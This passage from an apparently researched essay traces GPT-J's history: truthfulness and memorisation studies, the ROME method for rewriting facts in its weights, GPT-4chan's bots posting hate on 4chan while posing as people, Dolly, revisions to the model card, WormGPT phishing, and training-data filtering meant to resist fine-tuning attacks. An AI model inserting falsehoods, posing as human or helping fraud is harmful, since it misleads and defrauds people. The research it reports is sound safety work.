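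The best of these models was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for humans, so GPT-J answered at least 42% of them untruthfully. Its error rate on everyday questions would presumably be lower, because Lin and colleagues had picked topics on which people are often wrong. But users are also unlikely to notice a mistake on those topics.

The largest models were generally the least truthful. GPT-J was 17% less truthful than the smallest GPT-Neo, which has 125 million parameters. According to Lin and colleagues, this is expected if models learn falsehoods from their training text, since larger models imitate that text more closely. Someone who chose GPT-J over the smaller GPT-Neo models for its higher scores on the card could easily have assumed it was more truthful too.

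Lin and colleagues thought that fine-tuning models for some goal other than imitating web text was a more promising way to make them truthful than building larger ones. GPT-J had no such fine-tuning, so the card was right to tell users to "never depend" on it for factual accuracy. The card could have added that a more capable model may repeat misconceptions more often.

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated that GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of the Pile. They prompted the model with the beginnings of passages from the Pile and took the most likely token at each step. They counted a passage as memorised if the next 50 tokens matched the original exactly.

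GPT-J reproduced more of its training text when the prompt was longer. In a sample that deliberately included many duplicated passages, it completed 33% correctly when given 50 tokens and 65% when given 450. Larger models memorised more than smaller ones, and all of them memorised text better if it appeared many times in the training data.

One full pass through the Pile includes Wikipedia three times, scientific papers from PubMed Central twice and Books3 one and a half times, because Gao and colleagues gave extra weight to sources they considered high in quality. With these repeats the Pile comes to 1,254 GiB, or about 395 billion tokens at their average of 0.293 tokens per byte. Wang trained GPT-J on 402 billion tokens, slightly more than one pass. Books3 makes up 12% of the weighted text, and its repetition gave GPT-J more exposure to those copyrighted books than the size of the files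 would suggest.

For most users, the risk of the model reproducing memorised text was probably small. People rarely prompt a model with hundreds of tokens copied from its training data, and much of what a model memorises is harmless boilerplate such as software licences. But the Pile also contains private emails from employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. The card recommended having a human check the output, which can catch obscenities but would not have helped much with memorised text, because a reviewer has no easy way to recognise a paragraph from someone else's book.

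## How the model was used and the card rewritten, 2022 to 2026

EleutherAI had argued that interpretability researchers needed a model's weights. Eight months after GPT-J came out, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave a good example of why in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They looked for where a model stores a single fact and then overwrote that fact.

### Editing a fact inside the model

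Meng and colleagues first had to find where the model stored a fact. They searched mainly in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, and ran each prompt three times. In the first run, they gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded every intermediate result as it computed the answer, "Seattle". In the second, they added random noise to the numbers representing "Space Needle", which usually made the answer wrong. In the third, they kept the noise but restored the recorded result at one token and one layer, then measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

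Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single result at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Feedforward blocks accounted for much more of the effect at that token than attention did. Meng and colleagues concluded that the feedforward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

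If so, it should be possible to change a fact by changing one of those blocks. Meng and colleagues treated the block's second matrix, W, as a memory. A list of numbers k stands for the subject, and multiplying it by W gives another list, v, which carries what the model knows about that subject. They searched for a list v* that would make the model answer "Paris", and then changed W so that the Space Needle's own list, k*, would produce it:

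W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

C summarises the lists that the block normally receives and limits the disturbance to other facts. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. Multiplying W_new by k* cancels the denominator and leaves exactly v*. They called the method ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing. In GPT-J the matrix has 4,096 × 16,384 entries, about 1% of the model.

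They then tried to insert 2,000 false statements into GPT-J, one at a time. The first two columns below show the share of prompts on which the model gave the new falsehood a higher probability than the truth. The last column shows the share of prompts about similar subjects, such as other Seattle landmarks, on which it still gave the truth a higher probability.

| Method | Original wording | Rephrased | Similar subjects |
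|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning with limited changes | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| MEND (a second network makes the edit) | 97.4% | 53.6% | 53.9% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-J the falsehood, but the model then applied it to nearly all similar subjects. Limiting how much fine-tuning changed the model protected those subjects, but the edit then often failed when the wording changed. Only ROME did well at teaching the falsehood, protecting other subjects and handling changes in wording.

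OpenAI's API would not have allowed any of this. But Meng and colleagues warned that people could also edit a model's weights directly to add misinformation or bias. They noticed that edited models made up further plausible "facts", and advised against using language models as an authority in critical settings, much as Hallahan had on GPT-J's card.

Researchers have since questioned the first half of the work. *LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) points out that Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at once in some of their tests but credited the effect to the middle one. It also cites later work in which editing the middle-to-late layers worked best for some models. Its claim that the analysis covered only one architecture seems too strong, since Meng and colleagues reported results for other models in an appendix. ROME's success on GPT-J shows that editing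 the chosen layer works, but it doesn't prove that the model stores the fact only there.

GPT-J was still in use for this kind of research in April 2026. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) compares methods for making many edits in a row, with GPT-J as one of the base models. ROME deteriorated steeply as the edits accumulated, which is unsurprising because Meng and colleagues designed it for one edit at a time. The best method, LightEdit, leaves the weights unchanged, selects the relevant edits and supplies them in the prompt.

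### GPT-4chan

On 3 June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and popular YouTuber, published a video about a model he called GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned GPT-J on an existing dataset of posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where many users post racist, antisemitic and misogynist messages. His bots then used the model to post on the board while posing as people. According to The Gradient (2022), they wrote over 30,000 posts in a few days, 15,000 of them within 24 hours. The volume of posts eventually revealed that they were bots.

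Kilcher also put the model on Hugging Face, with a card that strongly recommended against deploying it without strict limits on scope, impact and duration. He had contacted the company beforehand, but its feature for restricting who could download a model was not ready. After complaints, Hugging Face hurriedly released a first version of that feature and soon afterwards disabled access completely. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere. Fortune (2022) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said the company would probably have tried to talk Kilcher out of it.

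Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, wrote that no research ethics board would have approved the experiment. Stanford professors Liang and Reich (2022) circulated a statement condemning it. They accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as detecting it, but objected to the deployment, in which bots had posted hateful messages without identifying themselves as bots. By 5 July the statement had 360 signatories, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Employees of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also signed, according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank*.

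Kilcher called the project a prank. He argued that users of /pol/ expect both bots and foul language, so the posts had hardly affected them. He asked his critics for "an actual, concrete instance" of harm, or at least a likely one that GPT-2 or the original GPT-J could not also have caused. He added that he had not released the code for the bots, that most websites require logins that would have stopped them, and that even 4chan had blocked him.

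Asking for a concrete instance of harm was a weak defence of the download, because any harm would come later, from other people, and would be hard to trace back to the model. The Gradient compared Kilcher's argument to publishing a malware toolkit and declaring it harmless a few days later. His argument that others could make the same thing from GPT-J was stronger. But doing so takes skill and time (the project took him about three months), and the download spared everyone else the work. He could have sent the model to researchers who asked for it, as he offered to do with the records of the bots' conversations.

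Some people who disliked the experiment may still have found the statement excessive. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* included the objection that a letter against one independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". Many of the signatories worked for companies and universities with far more power than Kilcher had. However, Liang and Reich had criticized only one act, which was unusually public.

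Kilcher also claimed that GPT-4chan was more truthful than GPT-3, citing its slightly higher score on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The Gradient attributed the higher score to the model having forgotten some of what it had learned. All these models had picked up enough popular misconceptions to do worse on that test than random guessing, so forgetting made its answers more random and raised its score.

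GPT-J's licence allowed Kilcher to fine-tune the model and publish the result, GPT-4chan. Hugging Face could take down its own copy but could not recall the others, which was the first risk that opponents of open release had warned about.

### Dolly

In March 2023 the software company Databricks made Dolly by fine-tuning GPT-J on 52,000 examples that Stanford researchers had used to make Alpaca, an instruction-following version of Meta's LLaMA model. In *Hello Dolly*, Willison (2023) wrote on 24 March that the original GPT-J was "extremely difficult to interact with" and that Dolly felt much more like ChatGPT. He regretted that the examples came with licence restrictions, since GPT-J had almost none, but expected someone to produce a free replacement soon.

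That is an impression, not a test score. Still, 52,000 examples is a tiny amount of text compared with the 402 billion tokens GPT-J was originally trained on. If an example averages 100 tokens, the whole set is about five million tokens, which would take less than 20 minutes to process once at the speed Wang gave for a small block of TPUs. GPT-J was almost two years old by then, and most of what it lacked as an assistant was evidently this short final stage of training.

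### The new section on use

On 29 March 2023, five days after Willison's post, Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI edited GPT-J's card. The commit history of *GPT-J 6B* lists the change only as "updated the use section" and gives no reason. Biderman edited the page again in June, so the current text may differ slightly from Skowron's.

The current version of *GPT-J 6B* keeps the two original sentences on intended use and adds a section headed "Out-of-scope use". This section states that GPT-J is not intended for deployment "without fine-tuning, supervision, and/or moderation", that it is not a product and "cannot be used for human-facing interactions", and that it may generate harmful or offensive text. It asks users to evaluate the risks of their own application and warns against using the model for translation or for languages other than English. It also explains that GPT-J will not respond the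 way ChatGPT does, because OpenAI fine-tuned ChatGPT to follow instructions, using human feedback among other methods.

This filled the largest gap in the 2021 card, which gave no advice on deployment. The section is also easier to find, because the guidance on use now comes before the training details instead of after them, as it did in an older copy of *GPT-J 6B*.

The new advice is not entirely consistent. The first sentence allows deployment if the developer fine-tunes the model, supervises it or moderates its output, and "and/or" suggests that any one of these is enough. The next sentence rules out human-facing use without exception, so it would forbid a fine-tuned, moderated chatbot that the first sentence allows. "Cannot" is also too strong for advice, because the unchanged Apache 2.0 licence still permits such a chatbot.

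EleutherAI had already used most of the wording for Pythia, a suite of models built for interpretability research and ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The commit history of EleutherAI's *pythia-12b-v0* (2023) dates the card for an early version of the largest model to 9 February. The card for Black and colleagues' GPT-NeoX-20B appeared the same day. EleutherAI later retrained the Pythia models, and the history of EleutherAI's *pythia-12b* (2023) shows that Skowron updated its card on 29 March, the day of the GPT-J edit.

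| | GPT-NeoX-20B | Early Pythia | Retrained Pythia | GPT-J-6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Research | Research | Research | None stated |
| Deployment | Not as it is | Not intended | Not intended | Not without fine-tuning, supervision and/or moderation |
| Users may adapt it for deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Implied |
| Human-facing use | Not without supervision | No | No | No |
| Out-of-scope section mentions harmful text | No | No | Yes | Yes |

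Small details of wording link GPT-J's card to the Pythia cards. The card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M*, the smallest early model, contains the typing error "not a in itself a product", which GPT-J's card repeats. In the early card, EleutherAI also wrote that human feedback helped ChatGPT "understand" instructions. It changed the word to "follow" on the cards for the retrained Pythia models, and GPT-J's card also has "follow".

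EleutherAI describes GPT-NeoX-20B as developed "primarily for research purposes" and gives research as the main purpose of Pythia, but GPT-J's card has never had such a statement. In the cards for the other models, EleutherAI still expressly allows users to fine-tune and adapt them for deployment under the Apache 2.0 licence, provided that users assess the risks and biases themselves. The GPT-NeoX-20B card also resolves the contradiction over human-facing use by adding "without supervision".

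The other cards include a request that users tell their audience that a machine wrote the text. GPT-J's card still has neither this request nor a warning about deliberate misuse, although the failure to tell readers that a machine wrote the text was one of the main complaints about GPT-4chan.

### WormGPT

In July 2023 the security firm SlashNext examined WormGPT, a chatbot that its seller advertised on a hacking forum as an alternative to ChatGPT for "all sorts of illegal stuff". SlashNext asked it for an email that would pressure an employee into paying a fake invoice, and found the result "remarkably persuasive". A licence cost between 500 and 5,000 euros.

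The link to GPT-J rests on the word of Rafael Morais, the 23-year-old Portuguese programmer behind the service. He told Krebs on Security (2023) that WormGPT had used GPT-J-6B since its launch, but he declined to discuss the source of the models that powered it. He was not an especially reliable witness, since he told Krebs that he was turning the project towards legitimate security work while the seller's account on the forums kept promising malware that antivirus programs would miss. His claim about GPT-J is plausible because the model was free and had not been trained to refuse requests. SlashNext's test could not confirm it, because the quality of an email is not enough to identify the model that wrote it.

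There is even less evidence of harm. Morais said about 200 customers had paid, which would be at least 100,000 euros at the advertised prices. Krebs named no victim of an email written by WormGPT and no sum lost to one. Morais, who was trying to look respectable and so had good reason to play down his product, said WormGPT was no different from any other uncensored model, or from ChatGPT with a prompt that gets around its restrictions. If he was right, GPT-J gave his customers little they could not have got elsewhere.

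The case doesn't closely match what either side predicted in 2021. EleutherAI had expected the worst actors to train their own models, and its critics had worried about people who could run a model but not train one. Morais's customers were apparently willing to pay him to run the model for them. By August he had started to block certain subjects, including ransomware and financial crime. He could do so because his customers used the model through his service. OpenAI had given this kind of control as a reason for its API.

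### Filtering the training data

By 2025 EleutherAI was looking for safeguards that would still work after someone downloaded a model's weights. Companies usually make a model safer after its main training, by teaching it to refuse or by suppressing what it knows, but anyone with the weights can undo this, often with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning dangerous material in the first place. EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute ran the study jointly, and the idea came from Biderman, who had created GPT-J's card.

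The approach departs from that of the Pile, whose builders had preferred to document troubling text and leave most of it in. O'Brien and colleagues chose biological weapons as their example and used harmless but related biology as a stand-in for the dangerous knowledge. A program first searched every training document for terms from a list, and about 92% of the documents passed. The researchers could then use a small classifier to select which of the rest to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the list had flagged.

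They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters, slightly larger than GPT-J, on filtered and unfiltered text. On one of the two tests of the unwanted biology, the filtered models scored no better than chance. Their scores did not drop noticeably on general tests, including three of the four tests listed on GPT-J's card.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier safeguards. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not bring the knowledge back, though it quickly disabled one of those earlier safeguards.

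O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the protection has limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. A second safeguard blocked this, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The 10,000-step attack also took only about 17 hours on two powerful graphics cards. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to obtain than the computing power, since the stand-in dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

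Filtering the training data would probably not have prevented GPT-4chan or WormGPT. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data, and the resulting models were not reliably safer. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get from only a few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. Kilcher supplied the offensive text himself, and writing a fraudulent invoice email requires no rare knowledge.

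EleutherAI still supports open release. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code, and list transparency, research and a wider distribution of power among the benefits of open weights. But they also cite "unique risks from downstream modifications and unmonitored use", and withheld the dataset of filtered training text as a precaution. In 2021 EleutherAI had placed more emphasis on the argument that secrecy could achieve little.

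A developer who releases weights close to the frontier now also has much less experience of comparable models to go on than EleutherAI had with GPT-J. EleutherAI's case for release in 2021 relied partly on the fact that a year had passed since GPT-3 without a catastrophe. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail closed ones by six to twelve months, and Raschka estimated that the gap was down to about three months in December 2026.
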